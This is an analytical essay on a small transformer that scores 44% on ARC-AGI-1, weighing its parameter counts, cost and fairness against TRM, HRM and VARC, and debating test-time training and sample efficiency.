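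Neri and colleagues count 960 tasks with 3,988 pairs of grids in HRM's training set, from which the program makes about 3.6 million altered training sequences. Wang and colleagues describe the set as about 1,000 examples, which is closer to the number of tasks than the number of pairs.

### How large is TRM?

The title of TRM's paper, *Less is More*, refers to a network with 7 million weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 contest, likewise credits TRM's scores to "only a 7M parameter network". mvakde objects that TRM also trains more than 100 million embedding weights, and says the same of HRM.

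That estimate is too low. By Neri and colleagues' exact count of 448,719,872, the embeddings make up 98.5% of TRM's weights.

The count follows from how TRM labels its data. Each embedding has 512 entries, so there must be 876,406 embeddings, or about 913 for each of the 960 tasks. The program generates up to 1,000 altered copies of each task, discards duplicates, and gives each remaining copy an embedding. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper specifies that all the pairs of grids in a copy share its embedding, whereas mvakde's December post described one embedding per pair.

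The size of the table can vary widely. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) describes a TRM with 50,911 embeddings, which would contain about 26 million weights. That set-up probably used fewer altered copies.

The paper on TRM discloses the embeddings in its section on training settings, and McGovern writes of 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings". The headline figure is also correct in one sense, because TRM uses the whole network but only one embedding to process a grid. The description mvakde suggests, 7 million "active" weights, would be accurate.

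Including embeddings in the parameter count can reverse a size comparison. If the 44% model has about 56 million weights, its network is eight times the size of TRM's. But its embeddings add only about 600,000, so with embeddings included, the model is about an eighth of TRM's size.

Weights are also hard to count for the other models. CompressARC trains 76,000 weights for each task, or about 30 million over the evaluation set. VARC adapts a separate copy of its network for each task, so storing all 400 copies would take 7.2 billion weights, although the program needs only one copy at a time.

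mvakde says the embeddings make TRM more like a lookup table. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest something similar: an embedding may act as a key that retrieves a program for the task, which the small network then carries out. They haven't tested this by looking inside the model.

A lookup table of this kind can't contain the answers to the test inputs, because training never includes those answers, so TRM's 44.6% is still valid. But the embeddings store some of what TRM learned about 960 tasks, so the score doesn't show that 7 million weights were enough to store all of it.

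### Models that score higher

Several models trained on ARC-style puzzles had passed 44% before mvakde reached it, and others have done so since. Most used more data or far more computing power.

VARC's extra data came from RE-ARC, a set of generated examples of the public training tasks. Hu and colleagues used 1,000 additional pairs for each of the 400 tasks, about 400,000 in total, which is a hundred times as many as HRM and TRM had before augmentation. The extra pairs add many more instances of each rule, but no new rules. mvakde objects to synthetic data and asks people who want to improve the 44% model not to add training data. Hu and colleagues don't report how VARC performs without RE-ARC in its first stage, so the benefit of the extra data is unknown.

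The Universal Reasoning Model of Gao and colleagues scored 53.8% in December 2025 with one attempt per test input. A second attempt would probably have added a few points, as one did for VARC (4.7 points). The model used the same data as HRM and TRM. It repeats four layers where TRM repeats two, and it was trained for twice as many passes over the data. It also mixes information between neighbouring tokens inside each layer, and without this mixing it scored 45.3%.

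In November 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* reported 50.0% for a version of TRM with one internal state instead of two. Some entries of the state change quickly and act as working memory, while others change slowly, and the model reads its answer only from the slower half. It trained for as many passes over the data as TRM but passed TRM's best score about halfway through. Even half of TRM's training time would be roughly 144 H100-hours, far more than mvakde's model needs.

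The same paper lists two other recursive designs at 47.5% and 47.4%. On ARC-AGI-2 they score 6.2% and 3.8%, below both TRM and the 44% model, which scores 7%. However, the difference between 6.2% and 7% is about one of that benchmark's 120 public tasks.

Shu and colleagues' looped vision transformer has the highest score in this group, 65.8%. mvakde's guess that a transformer can reach 65% therefore looks reasonable for looped designs, but no plain transformer has yet come close as a single model.

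### What is new about the 44% model

TRM had already matched the 44% score in October 2025, and VARC had passed it. Gao and colleagues mention VARC in their December paper, so VARC was known at least three months before mvakde reported 44%.

Researchers also knew that two-dimensional positions were important. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* had argued for them, although Hu and colleagues point out that its model could only fit individual training tasks, not solve unseen ones. VARC then showed their value on the evaluation set. mvakde writes about not understanding why nobody else had tried a transformer with "the most obvious representation", but Hu and colleagues had done almost exactly that.

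Many of the improvements in mvakde's second version were already standard in this field. mvakde credits part of the gain to RMSNorm and SwiGLU, which HRM and TRM had both used. Gao and colleagues provide independent evidence that SwiGLU matters. When they replaced it with an ungated function in a simplified version of their model, the score fell from 45.25% to 29.75%. Joint training on all the tasks and voting over altered copies also came from earlier work.

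The three-dimensional positions are a more original contribution, though a modest one. HRM, TRM and VARC don't need a third coordinate because they don't write the output after the input. With a very small change to a standard method, mvakde got a plain next-token predictor to match TRM. Earlier plain transformers on the same kind of data had scored between 21% and 24%.

The clearest advance is the low cost, which comes partly from how the program stores grids. TRM places every grid on a canvas of 900 cells and applies 42 layers in a single turn, which takes 37,800 calculations, counting one for each layer at each position. For a task with ten-by-ten grids, mvakde's model passes a sequence of 223 tokens through eight layers, which takes 1,784. Its layers are probably wider and need about twice as much computation each, so it uses roughly a tenth of TRM's computation per training example,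 or less if TRM takes several turns. The rest of the cost gap must come from other differences, such as training on fewer examples and using faster software.

ARM's reported cost of $3 suggests that recursive models can also be much cheaper than TRM. If that figure covers training as well as answering, much of TRM's cost came from how it was built and trained rather than from recursion itself. ARM still cost more than four times as much as the 44% model and scored slightly lower. No other model in the table has a published total cost close to the 44% model's 67 cents.

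## Whether training on the evaluation puzzles is fair

The 44% model, HRM and TRM all train on material from the same 400 puzzles used to score them. In most of machine learning, training on the test set makes a score worthless. Since December 2025, people have argued over whether mvakde's method counts as training on the test set, often misunderstanding each other because each evaluation task contains several kinds of material.

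### What each model had access to

Both of mvakde's models trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs. Only the 27.5% model also trained on the test inputs, and neither model trained on the test outputs.

The experimenter, mvakde, could also score each version of the program against the public answers. The network never receives those scores, but they can influence its design.

| Solver | The task's demonstration pairs | Its test inputs | Its test outputs | Other evaluation tasks |
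|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% model | Trains on them | Trains on them | No access | Trains on all but their test outputs |
| 44% model | Trains on them | Reads them to answer | No access | Trains on their demonstration pairs |
| HRM and TRM | Train on them | Read them to answer | No access | Train on their demonstration pairs |
| CompressARC | Trains on them | Trains on them | No access | No access |
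| Frozen language model | Reads them in its prompt | Reads them in its prompt | May have trained on public ones | May have trained on public ones |

The 44% model trained on answers from the evaluation tasks, namely the output grids in the demonstration pairs, but not on the test questions. Without those grids it couldn't have learned the rules. In September 2026 a Hacker News reader asked for a simple explanation of the dispute. The most detailed reply, which mvakde praised, described the evaluation set as questions with hidden answers and wrongly said the model had trained only to predict the questions. The reader's own guess, that the evaluation tasks came with worked examples, was closer to the truth, and the reader couldn't see why training on those would be controversial.

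Some of the confusion comes from the word "train", which can refer to the training set of tasks or to the demonstration pairs inside any task. The same word confused readers of HRM's paper in 2025. Cole and Osman, in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), call a task's demonstration pairs "training examples", even when the task belongs to the evaluation set.

ARC is a meta-learning benchmark, which tests how well a system learns something new, so each item has to include something to learn from. An ARC item is therefore a puzzle with its own tiny training set, whereas an item in an ordinary benchmark might be one labeled photograph.

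So neither model trained on the test answers. In its earlier analysis of HRM, ARC Prize concluded that training on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs involved no leakage, because HRM never trained on their test pairs. The same reasoning applies to the 44% model, but it doesn't settle whether there was leakage for the 27.5% model, which trained on the test inputs, and those are half of each test pair.

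### Learning from the test inputs

One reader on Hacker News recalled a "community note" on X about mvakde's earlier 27.5% model. Users can attach these notes to posts they consider misleading. According to the note, the approach was "fundamentally flawed" because it used the inputs in pretraining, which was leakage and a universally recognised mistake.

The usual reason for this rule is that training on test inputs can give a model information it will lack in actual use. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on the text of 1,000 test emails, without their labels, before using it to classify them. The filter may pick up patterns specific to the senders and products in those emails. Its score will then overstate how well it classifies new emails, which it can't be trained on in advance.

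Every ARC solver receives the test input before it has to answer, and a person will naturally study it. In the puzzle with the painted rows, each demonstration has one coloured cell but the test input has two, so anyone who looks at the test input learns that the rule must handle two. mvakde gave a similar example in November 2025, in which the test input showed that a pattern could also be rotated. Training on such a grid can prepare a network for a kind of input that the demonstrations don't contain, but it doesn't give the network the correct output.

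mvakde's main defence is that this is transductive learning, a method that dates from the 1990s. In ordinary, inductive learning, a system uses labelled examples to find a general rule that it can apply to any later input. In transductive learning, the system also receives the particular unlabelled inputs it has to classify, and it only needs to get those right.

Suppose a point at 1 on a number line is red, a point at 10 is blue, and the system has to colour a point at 6. With only this information, it would choose blue, the colour of the nearer point. Now suppose it also has to colour points at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The point at 6 is then part of an unbroken run that starts at the red point, with a gap before 9, so red looks more likely. The system has changed its answer without seeing another label. The extra points help only if points that lie together tend to have the same colour, and they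 can mislead the system if not.

ARC researchers also use "transduction" in a different sense, for any solver that produces the output grid directly instead of writing a program to do so. ARC Prize describes HRM this way. The 44% model is transductive in that sense too, but it doesn't learn from unlabelled test inputs, so mvakde's defence of doing so is unnecessary. Much of the September discussion concerned that practice, which mvakde had already dropped.

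The community note was wrong to call the practice a universally recognised mistake. It was also wrong about pretraining, since the 27.5% model had none. But an established method can still be unsuitable for a particular test, depending on what the score is supposed to measure. Training on the test inputs would invalidate a score meant to show how a finished network handles inputs it has never seen. An ARC score for a program of this kind shows how well the program, including its training, handles a new batch of puzzles. The program could also train on the test inputs of any later batch, so the score doesn't depend on information that would be missing next time.

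Training on test inputs has weaker precedent than training on demonstration pairs. HRM and TRM didn't do it, and in December mvakde named CompressARC as the only earlier approach that did. The 27.5% model therefore used available information that most of its competitors did not, and readers of the December chart needed to know that.

There is little sign that the information raised the score, since the newer design did no better when it also trained on inputs. However, it is unclear from the post whether those inputs included the evaluation tasks' test inputs or came only from the demonstration pairs.

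mvakde still considers training on test inputs legitimate and argues that refusing to learn from them makes no sense for anyone who wants machines to keep learning in use. The 44% model dropped it partly to avoid the controversy. In the March draft, mvakde wrote that this "completely negates" the criticism, which is true of the objection to test inputs but not of the others.

### What ARC Prize's policy covers

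Some critics appealed instead to ARC Prize's testing policy, which includes the principle that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". One Hacker News participant cited this principle in a discussion of whether the 44% model was cheating. mvakde replies that the test taker is the system's designer, and that the rule is meant to stop designers from building knowledge of the evaluation tasks into their systems.

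The sentence appears under the heading "Dataset Security". ARC Prize then explains that evaluation data must stay private, describes the public and hidden sets, and lists precautions such as agreements that stop companies from keeping the tasks. Nothing in that passage restricts what a program may do with a task after receiving it.

mvakde's reading of "test taker" is doubtful, though. Elsewhere in the same policy, ARC Prize writes of test-takers "whether AI or human", which clearly includes the machine. A better defence is that neither the designer nor the program knows what the test will be when the test is on hidden tasks. To check an open-source entry, ARC Prize's staff open the entrant's notebook, replace the dataset with hidden tasks and start the run, which has to finish within 12 hours. A program that trains during those hours is learning during the test, not before it.

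The disagreement is over whether the trained network or the program that trains it is taking the test. The network has already practised on the tasks when it gives its first answer, while the program starts with random weights and no knowledge of the hidden tasks. mvakde thinks the program is taking the test. A critic objected that the model's success depended on the size and shape of this particular dataset, and mvakde replied in September that the training algorithm matters and the weights are irrelevant. The objection is a good reason not to expect the trained network to be useful elsewhere, but ARC doesn't require it to be.

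Another passage in the policy better supports the critics. ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for everyone, so that no one benefits from "additional information, context, strategy, or answers". A program that trains on hundreds of tasks together arguably has more context than a person or a language model that works on one at a time.

ARC Prize's own decisions, however, suggest that it accepts such training. It ran HRM's entire program, including the training, on hidden tasks and accepted the result. Test-time training was well established by then. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists a verified score of 47.5% on semi-private tasks for a team from MIT and Cornell that used it. According to ARC Prize, the winning entry in the 2025 contest combined a test-time-trained model with parts based on TRM. mvakde is therefore right that the organisers allow the practice, and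 also that the policy could be worded more clearly.

The time limit helps explain why the contest allows this training. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of research on the benchmark, says the contest deliberately fixes the machine and caps the running time because contestants are supposed to acquire skills efficiently. Changing a network's weights is one way to acquire a skill, and the time a program spends doing so counts toward the same limit as the rest of its work.

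All of this concerns hidden tasks, but the 44% comes from the public set, which anyone may use for research and development, so secrecy rules don't apply to the score. ARC Prize asks people who share such results to state which data they used, how they tested, and that ARC Prize hasn't verified the score. mvakde's April post identifies the public set and explains the training, but it doesn't state that the score is unverified by ARC Prize.

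Under the policy, ARC Prize also accepts a new ARC-AGI-1 result only if the public and semi-private scores are within ten percentage points of each other. HRM's nine-point drop met this standard. The 44% model would need to score at least 34% on the semi-private set to meet it.

### Comparisons with exams

TZubiri, a critic on Hacker News, compared the method to how other students at university had practised on copies of old exams, which were sometimes identical to the one they were about to sit. The copies didn't include answers, but the students still gained an advantage. On this view, training on a test without its answers is less serious than training with them, but still unacceptable.

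mvakde, who posts there as evilmathkid, agreed that those students were cheating, because they had taken more time than the exam allowed. The 44% model, by contrast, was like someone born during the exam, who receives a training set and the questions and has to learn everything on the spot. It would also finish well within the contest's time limit. When TZubiri answered that taking a textbook into an exam would also be cheating, mvakde replied that it depends on whether the exam is open-book.

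One comparison fits the network, and the other fits its designer. The network starts from nothing and finishes within the time limit, but its designer had the 400 public evaluation tasks and their answers for months. TZubiri's comparison therefore describes the public score quite well, though it wouldn't describe a score on hidden tasks. It fits because the designer could tune the program to the public tasks, not because the network trained on demonstration pairs.

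TZubiri's last point was that the problem with putting a benchmark in the training data isn't moral. It defeats the benchmark's purpose, TZubiri argued, because the resulting model is good at that benchmark and nothing else. The 44% model is good only at ARC-AGI-1, but to solve a test input it still has to apply a rule to a grid whose answer it has never seen, which is what the benchmark is meant to test.

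Established researchers had argued on both sides in December, but mvakde's posts preserve little of what they wrote. The March draft includes a reminder to link to posts by "Lucas", Howard and Susan. The finished version credits comments by "Steven and Chew" with clarifying the policy. In September, mvakde recommended a 19 December post by Lucas Beyer, a computer-vision researcher, as a good explanation of the exam comparison. These references identify mvakde's supporters better than the critics, whose objections survive mostly in mvakde's own list.

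### Receiving all the tasks at once

Of all the criticisms, mvakde came closest to accepting the one about joint training. People rarely receive hundreds of problems at once and usually attempt them one at a time. Most earlier systems with test-time training also adapted to each task separately. A Hacker News commenter predicted that the model would not reach 44% if it had to answer each puzzle before receiving the next.

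Joint training can't reveal a task's rule directly, because *ARC Prize 2025* says every task requires "independent rule discovery". It can only teach the network simpler operations that the tasks share. The public evaluation tasks are especially useful for this because they are harder than the training tasks. A solver that learned only from the training tasks and one new puzzle would have much less help in moving from easy examples to a hard problem.

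When mvakde trained a separate network on each evaluation task, the score was 20%, which shows that joint training matters. But that experiment removed more data than the objection requires. Each network was trained without the 400 public training tasks as well as without the other evaluation tasks, and a solver that received new puzzles one at a time could still use the public training tasks. It would probably score between 20% and 44%, but nothing mvakde has published shows where in that range.

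A direct test would train a new network for each evaluation task, using that task's demonstration pairs and the whole public training set. At roughly 24 cents a run, all 400 runs would cost about $96. A random sample of 100 tasks would cost $24 and should be enough to tell a score near 20% from one near 44%. Replacing the other evaluation tasks with unrelated puzzles would also be a useful test, since one participant suspected that this would lower the score.

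Adapting to tasks one at a time isn't necessarily a handicap, since VARC scored higher when it adapted to each evaluation task separately than to all of them together. But VARC had many extra examples of the training tasks, so mvakde's model might not behave the same way.

The issue would also matter less in a test on hidden tasks. The program could train on all 800 public tasks, including their answers, because none of them would count towards the score. If it received the 100 semi-private tasks together, then for any one task, the other 99 would make up only about 11% of the tasks it learned from.

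Receiving the tasks together is also normal in the contest. Entrants' programs process the whole hidden set in one run and submit all their answers at the end, with no feedback on individual answers to learn from. People sometimes benefit from seeing a whole exam too. One participant described reading every question first because some questions helped with others, and mvakde remembered doing much the same. The objection is therefore a poor reason to disqualify the score, though it does mean that 44% shouldn't be read as the model's chance of solving a single puzzle that arrives alone.

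### Which comparisons are fair

HRM and TRM are the fairest comparisons for the 44% model because they had the same access to the evaluation tasks and their makers could check scores on the same public set. However, the 44% model may have used more puzzle collections.

The comparison with CompressARC, which mvakde includes in the chart of similar models, is less fair. CompressARC learns each task without any other puzzles, so its 20% is best compared with mvakde's result from separate training. Most of the gap between 20% and 44% seems to come from learning from other tasks, so the gap is not evidence that mvakde's network learns more from the same material.

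A participant in the September discussion accepted that updating weights during the test might not be cheating, but thought it made comparisons unfair because the other models don't do it. mvakde answered that most contest entries do, including those based on language models. The largest commercial models don't, but mvakde expects their makers to adopt the practice once someone gets it to work reliably at scale.

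A frozen model receives the demonstration pairs in its prompt along with the test input, but it can't use them to change its weights, and it doesn't receive the other hidden tasks. However, it has already learned from an enormous amount of material, and the policy sets no limit on the computing power or money that goes into pretraining. The public tasks and their answers have been online since 2019, which is why mvakde dismisses language models' scores on the public set. Developers can also train models on puzzles similar to the hidden tasks. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training tasks before it scored 75.7% on the semi-private set in December 2024.

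Ranking mvakde's 44% model against a frozen language model by score alone would be misleading. But mvakde's model shows more clearly how much a network can learn from a few hundred puzzles, because the language model's earlier training is too large and too poorly documented to separate from what it learns in the test.

mvakde has proposed a contest rule that would remove this difference: every model would have to train from scratch after submission. The 44% model shows that such a rule is practical, and contests in training small language models already limit computing in similar ways. mvakde argues that the rule would also guarantee that no one used synthetic data, but it wouldn't do so by itself. An entrant could submit a program that invents thousands of new puzzles at the start of the run and then trains on them. To keep synthetic data out, the organisers would have to restrict what the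 submitted code may generate as well as when the network may train, and they would then have to decide whether mvakde's rotated and recoloured copies were still allowed.

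## What the result says about learning from few examples

A contest that banned earlier training could compare how much different systems learn from the same data. Interest in that question led mvakde to build the 44% model. In the post, mvakde calls sample efficiency the most important problem in AI and describes the project as an attempt to find its limits with transformers and current methods.

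One system is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same score from fewer examples, or a higher score from the same examples. To measure this, a researcher has to decide what counts as an example and whether to count knowledge the system got in some other way.

### Counting the examples

mvakde writes that ARC offers "only a 1000 puzzles". That is one of several possible counts. The table uses the collections behind the 27.5% model and HRM, because mvakde doesn't specify exactly which tasks the 44% model trained on.

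| What counts as one example | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| A demonstration pair of the task at hand | 3 |
| A task | 960 |
| A pair of grids | 4,000 |
| An altered copy of a pair | 3.2 million |

The first row describes the example pairs available to the solver for a new rule, usually two to five according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Three pairs alone aren't enough for the 44% model, whose score falls to 20% when it is trained on each task separately. The model needs about 4,000 pairs to learn the whole skill from random weights.

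The 3.2 million copies are a poor measure of data, because the program derives them all mechanically from those 4,000 pairs. Their number mostly reflects how much computing the training takes. mvakde describes the cut in augmentations between the two versions as "more sample efficient", which is true only if copies count as examples. If we count tasks or pairs instead, a model that sees fewer copies of the same puzzles has learned from the same amount of data.

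By the same count, the 44% model is about as sample-efficient as TRM, and its advantage is that it uses less computing. In the September discussion on Hacker News, mvakde argued that a fair test of sample efficiency has to limit the cost, because anyone can get more out of the same examples by using a larger network or training it for longer. On that view, 44% for 67 cents is a real advance, but only in how much a model can learn from the data on a fixed budget. A researcher with few examples and plenty of money would have little reason to prefer the 44% model to TRM.

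A single score also can't show how quickly a system learns as examples are added. ARC Prize's experiments on HRM come closest, where using 960 tasks instead of 400 added ten points. mvakde could plot a fuller curve for the 44% model by training it with 50, 100, 200 and 400 of the public training tasks. At no more than 67 cents a run, five runs at each size would cost less than $14.

### Knowledge that the designer supplies

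None of these counts includes the knowledge about the puzzles that mvakde built into the program. The three-dimensional positions encode which input cell matches each output cell. The altered copies add the assumption that a task stays essentially the same across about 2.9 million combinations of orientation and recolouring.

In the puzzle with the painted rows, the demonstrations contain only blue and green cells, but the test input contains a red one and a yellow one. A person concludes without help that the rule doesn't depend on the colour. A network that trains on recoloured copies has already practised the rule with red and yellow cells, so it doesn't have to draw that conclusion. Without the copies, it would have to learn from other tasks that colours are usually interchangeable and then apply this to a new task.

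Augmentation matters to the claim about sample efficiency because part of the 44% reflects mvakde's knowledge of the puzzles rather than how much a transformer can learn from 4,000 pairs. mvakde makes the same criticism more bluntly: "I hate that I used it, ignore everyone who thinks its okay". According to the post, there are a few obvious ways to do without augmentation, which it doesn't describe, and the difficulty is keeping training cheap.

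The case against augmentation can be overstated, though. ARC requires core knowledge, which someone has to supply to a program. If the training tasks introduce all of it, as ARC Prize intends, ARC is also a favourable case for learning from few examples. The result does not show what a network could learn from 4,000 pairs about a subject without such a careful introduction.

### What people bring to the puzzles

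People who argue that machines learn inefficiently usually compare them with humans, who can solve most ARC tasks after seeing three example pairs. One participant in the September discussion called human sample efficiency unbelievably good and said language models were vastly behind. Another objected that nobody starts these puzzles from scratch, because people have already had a great deal of training, some of it through evolution before they were born. A third mentioned videos of adults trying a simple video game for the first time and struggling with basic mechanics because they have no framework for them.

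The objection is sound. By the time children have core knowledge, at about four, they have spent roughly 17,500 hours seeing and handling objects, assuming twelve waking hours a day. The 44% model has had no such experience. A person's three examples and the model's 4,000 pairs therefore measure different things, because the person is adding one rule to years of experience while the model is learning everything it knows from those pairs.

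People still have an advantage that the objection doesn't explain. Their 17,500 hours of experience included few or no ARC puzzles, yet that experience helps them solve the puzzles. The 44% model was trained only on puzzles in the format of the test. The more interesting human ability may be to apply general experience to an unfamiliar task. mvakde is unsure that a general ability to reason exists and suggests that people may be specialised too.

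### How language models score

Large language models have also had a vast amount of earlier training, and they now solve nearly all of these puzzles. The table compares some verified scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 20 November 2026, with the 44% model's scores on public tasks.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
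| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 22.7% | 1.9% | No score |
| 44% model | 44% | 7% | No score |

Ten entries in ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models. mvakde's claim that the small transformer beats "many LLMs" is still true of some, such as Nvidia's model, but the leading LLMs score more than 50 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 and almost 90 points higher on ARC-AGI-2.

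ARC Prize's list doesn't include costs, but earlier results show how quickly they fell. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 at $200 per task, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later matched it for 49 cents, about 400 times less. In November 2025, before either of mvakde's models existed, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 48.5% for 3.1 cents per task. Leaving out pretraining, that is about 18 times the 44% model's cost of 0.17 cents. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, at a cost per task that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible.

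mvakde's post credits the 75% to o1, an earlier OpenAI model. The score was o3's. The slip doesn't affect the argument that mvakde builds on it, which is that a language model can learn almost any task with enough data.

### Whether the gains come from ARC-like training

mvakde goes further and argues that language models "are learning to solve ARC tasks, not learn general abstract reasoning". On this view, their scores depend mainly on how many artificial ARC-like puzzles their developers use in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers train a model on particular kinds of task. If so, their success would reveal little about learning from few examples.

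mvakde argues that post-training produces language models' gains on ARC, probably through ARC-like data. Early language models did terribly on ARC, so pretraining on text doesn't by itself give a model the ability to reason about new problems. Then o3 succeeded, which mvakde attributes to post-training. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, scores fell sharply, even for models that reason at length before they answer (o3 got about 3%). A model that had learned general reasoning from the first version should have done well on the second. Reasoning models have since improved on ARC-AGI-2, while base models remain "stuck at single digits".

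The last step is the weakest. The post gives no figures for base models, and the term has two meanings. It usually means a model that has only been pretrained. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses "Base LLMs" for models that answer in a single attempt without extended reasoning, and such a model may have had plenty of post-training. If mvakde means ARC Prize's category, the low scores show that reasoning at length before answering helps, which is a different conclusion. Even if post-training accounts for all the gains, it can include practice in mathematics and programming, which might also improve reasoning about grids. To isolate the effect of ARC-like puzzles, a developer would have to post-train two copies of a model, one with such puzzles and one without. No published experiment of this kind supports mvakde's claim.

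ARC Prize, which has no obvious reason to belittle its own benchmark, came to a partly similar view. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those they know, provided they know the general area well. A benchmark can then become too easy even if its test tasks stay secret, because a model with enough experience of the public tasks will also handle hidden ones that closely resemble them. ARC Prize believes this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it can't tell whether developers intended it.

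Its main evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize sends the grids as plain numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. It must have learned these colours from ARC material in its training data. Such exposure is unsurprising for public puzzles, and knowing that 3 is green doesn't help anyone find a rule. The passage doesn't show how much the exposure helped, and ARC Prize says it can't measure the effect.

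Hidden tasks do rule out the simplest explanation, that models recite answers from the internet. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, whose answers aren't online, and only slightly higher on the 400 public tasks. If training on ARC-like tasks explains the score, the model must have learned something that works on rules that weren't in its training.

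Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, a commercial model qualifies for verification only if its provider earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many customers needs a model that is good at more than benchmarks. mvakde suspects instead that companies train for benchmarks because customers look at the scores. Both pressures could exist at once, since a company can sell a useful general model and still train it on thousands of grid puzzles.

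ARC-AGI-3 is a better test, because years of practice on static grids shouldn't be enough to master interactive games without instructions. At first the results supported mvakde's view. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%. Several models still score far lower on the games than on the grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, for example, solves more than 80% of ARC-AGI-2 and under 3% of ARC-AGI-3. High scores on the grid puzzles therefore don't guarantee success on a new format, although the games also require exploration and a good memory.

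But the reset lasted only a few months. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games with ARC Prize's standard test software, in a run that cost about $26,000. With software that preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000. Astra still scored 96.7% with the same software when its reasoning setting was "none", so at least on these games, a model no longer needs extended reasoning to score above single digits.

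Players of these games learn the rules by seeing what each action does, so the number of actions Astra needed is also a measure of its sample efficiency. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

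mvakde's statement that language models "are not sample efficient in any way" is therefore wrong about how they now learn within a task. It may still be right about their education as a whole, which takes far more data than a person could read in a lifetime.

The rapid progress doesn't entirely refute the claim about training data, however. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and so could have trained it on similar games. The same is probably true of GPT-6, which came out more than five months after ARC-AGI-3 launched. Opus 5 easily beat Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but its results were not statistically better on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning, as one would expect if some of the gain were specific to ARC.

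Training on similar puzzles has very likely raised language models' scores by some unknown amount. But one model works out hidden games in fewer moves than most people, which doesn't fit well with the stronger claim that language models have learned only ARC. Either that model reasons about new problems, or training on similar games now produces something hard to distinguish from such reasoning.

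### A model that can only solve ARC

mvakde's own model has certainly learned only ARC, and several people on Hacker News thought this defeated the purpose of the benchmark. ARC is supposed to work like an intelligence test, one of them argued, and the 44% model is a system that can do nothing except take the test. Some called it overfitted. That word doesn't quite fit, because the model does solve new problems of the kind it trained on. Its problem is scope.

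The most careful version of the criticism relied on the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how a machine can tell which of the many things it knows are relevant to its situation. The critic argued that ARC's designers had solved this problem for mvakde in advance by assembling a small set of tasks that covers the necessary concepts. Nobody provides such a set in the outside world. The critic imagined someone secretly replacing a commercial language model with the 44% model and asking it to write code or answer questions, and said it would fail completely. In the critic's view, succeeding at everything by the same method would require a thousand brilliantly chosen examples that covered all of human thought.

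mvakde's reply was again that the training procedure matters and the weights don't. For a well-defined job, one would choose a small dataset that covers it, train a network on that, and let the network go on learning while it works. For a very broad job the dataset would become enormous and the result would resemble a language model, which could then also adapt to each new problem. mvakde admitted to having no hard evidence for this and said that much remained unsolved.

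Chollet's definition of intelligence partly supports each side. It concerns how efficiently a system acquires skills, which favours judging the procedure. But it also requires the system to solve problems its makers didn't design it for, and mvakde designed this program for coloured grids. For instance, the position scheme and the recolouring wouldn't make sense for learning grammar from example sentences, but the more general recipe of using one network for many small tasks, with a learned vector for each, might carry over.

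The closest test of that procedure so far is ARC-AGI-2, where the score falls to 7%. mvakde thinks ARC-AGI-3 would require significant changes and a much larger network. A fairer test would apply the procedure, with as few changes as possible, to a set of small learning problems that don't involve grids. Until someone does this, it is a reasonable hypothesis that the procedure generalises, but only one success supports it.

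### Proposed rules and forecasts

Now that language models have nearly solved the first two versions of ARC-AGI, mvakde would like ARC Prize to turn them into tests of sample efficiency and disallow synthetic data. ARC Prize expressed a related view in January 2026, when *ARC Prize 2025* described high accuracy on these formats as mostly a matter of engineering, while efficiency still needed new scientific ideas.

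The proposed ban on training before submission would serve this purpose, but entrants could still build hand-written knowledge into their programs. The brute-force search that did best in the 2020 contest would comply with the ban, although its makers supplied most of its knowledge. mvakde objects to such built-in knowledge as much as to synthetic data, but no simple rule could exclude it, because every design contains some. The organisers could limit it indirectly by testing each program on several families of puzzles, including at least one that entrants hadn't seen.

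mvakde's forecasts are bolder than the proposals. The first is that a transformer can reach 65% on the public evaluation set with few modifications. mvakde hadn't expected to get as far as 45% without new ideas and, having nearly done so, became "pretty sure" of 65%. The pooled 55% is weak evidence for this, and so far only a looped transformer has passed 65%. The post also predicts that custom code for the graphics card could cut the cost to a tenth, or about 7 cents. This seems easier to achieve, since it requires no improvement in what the model learns, but nobody has reported doing it.

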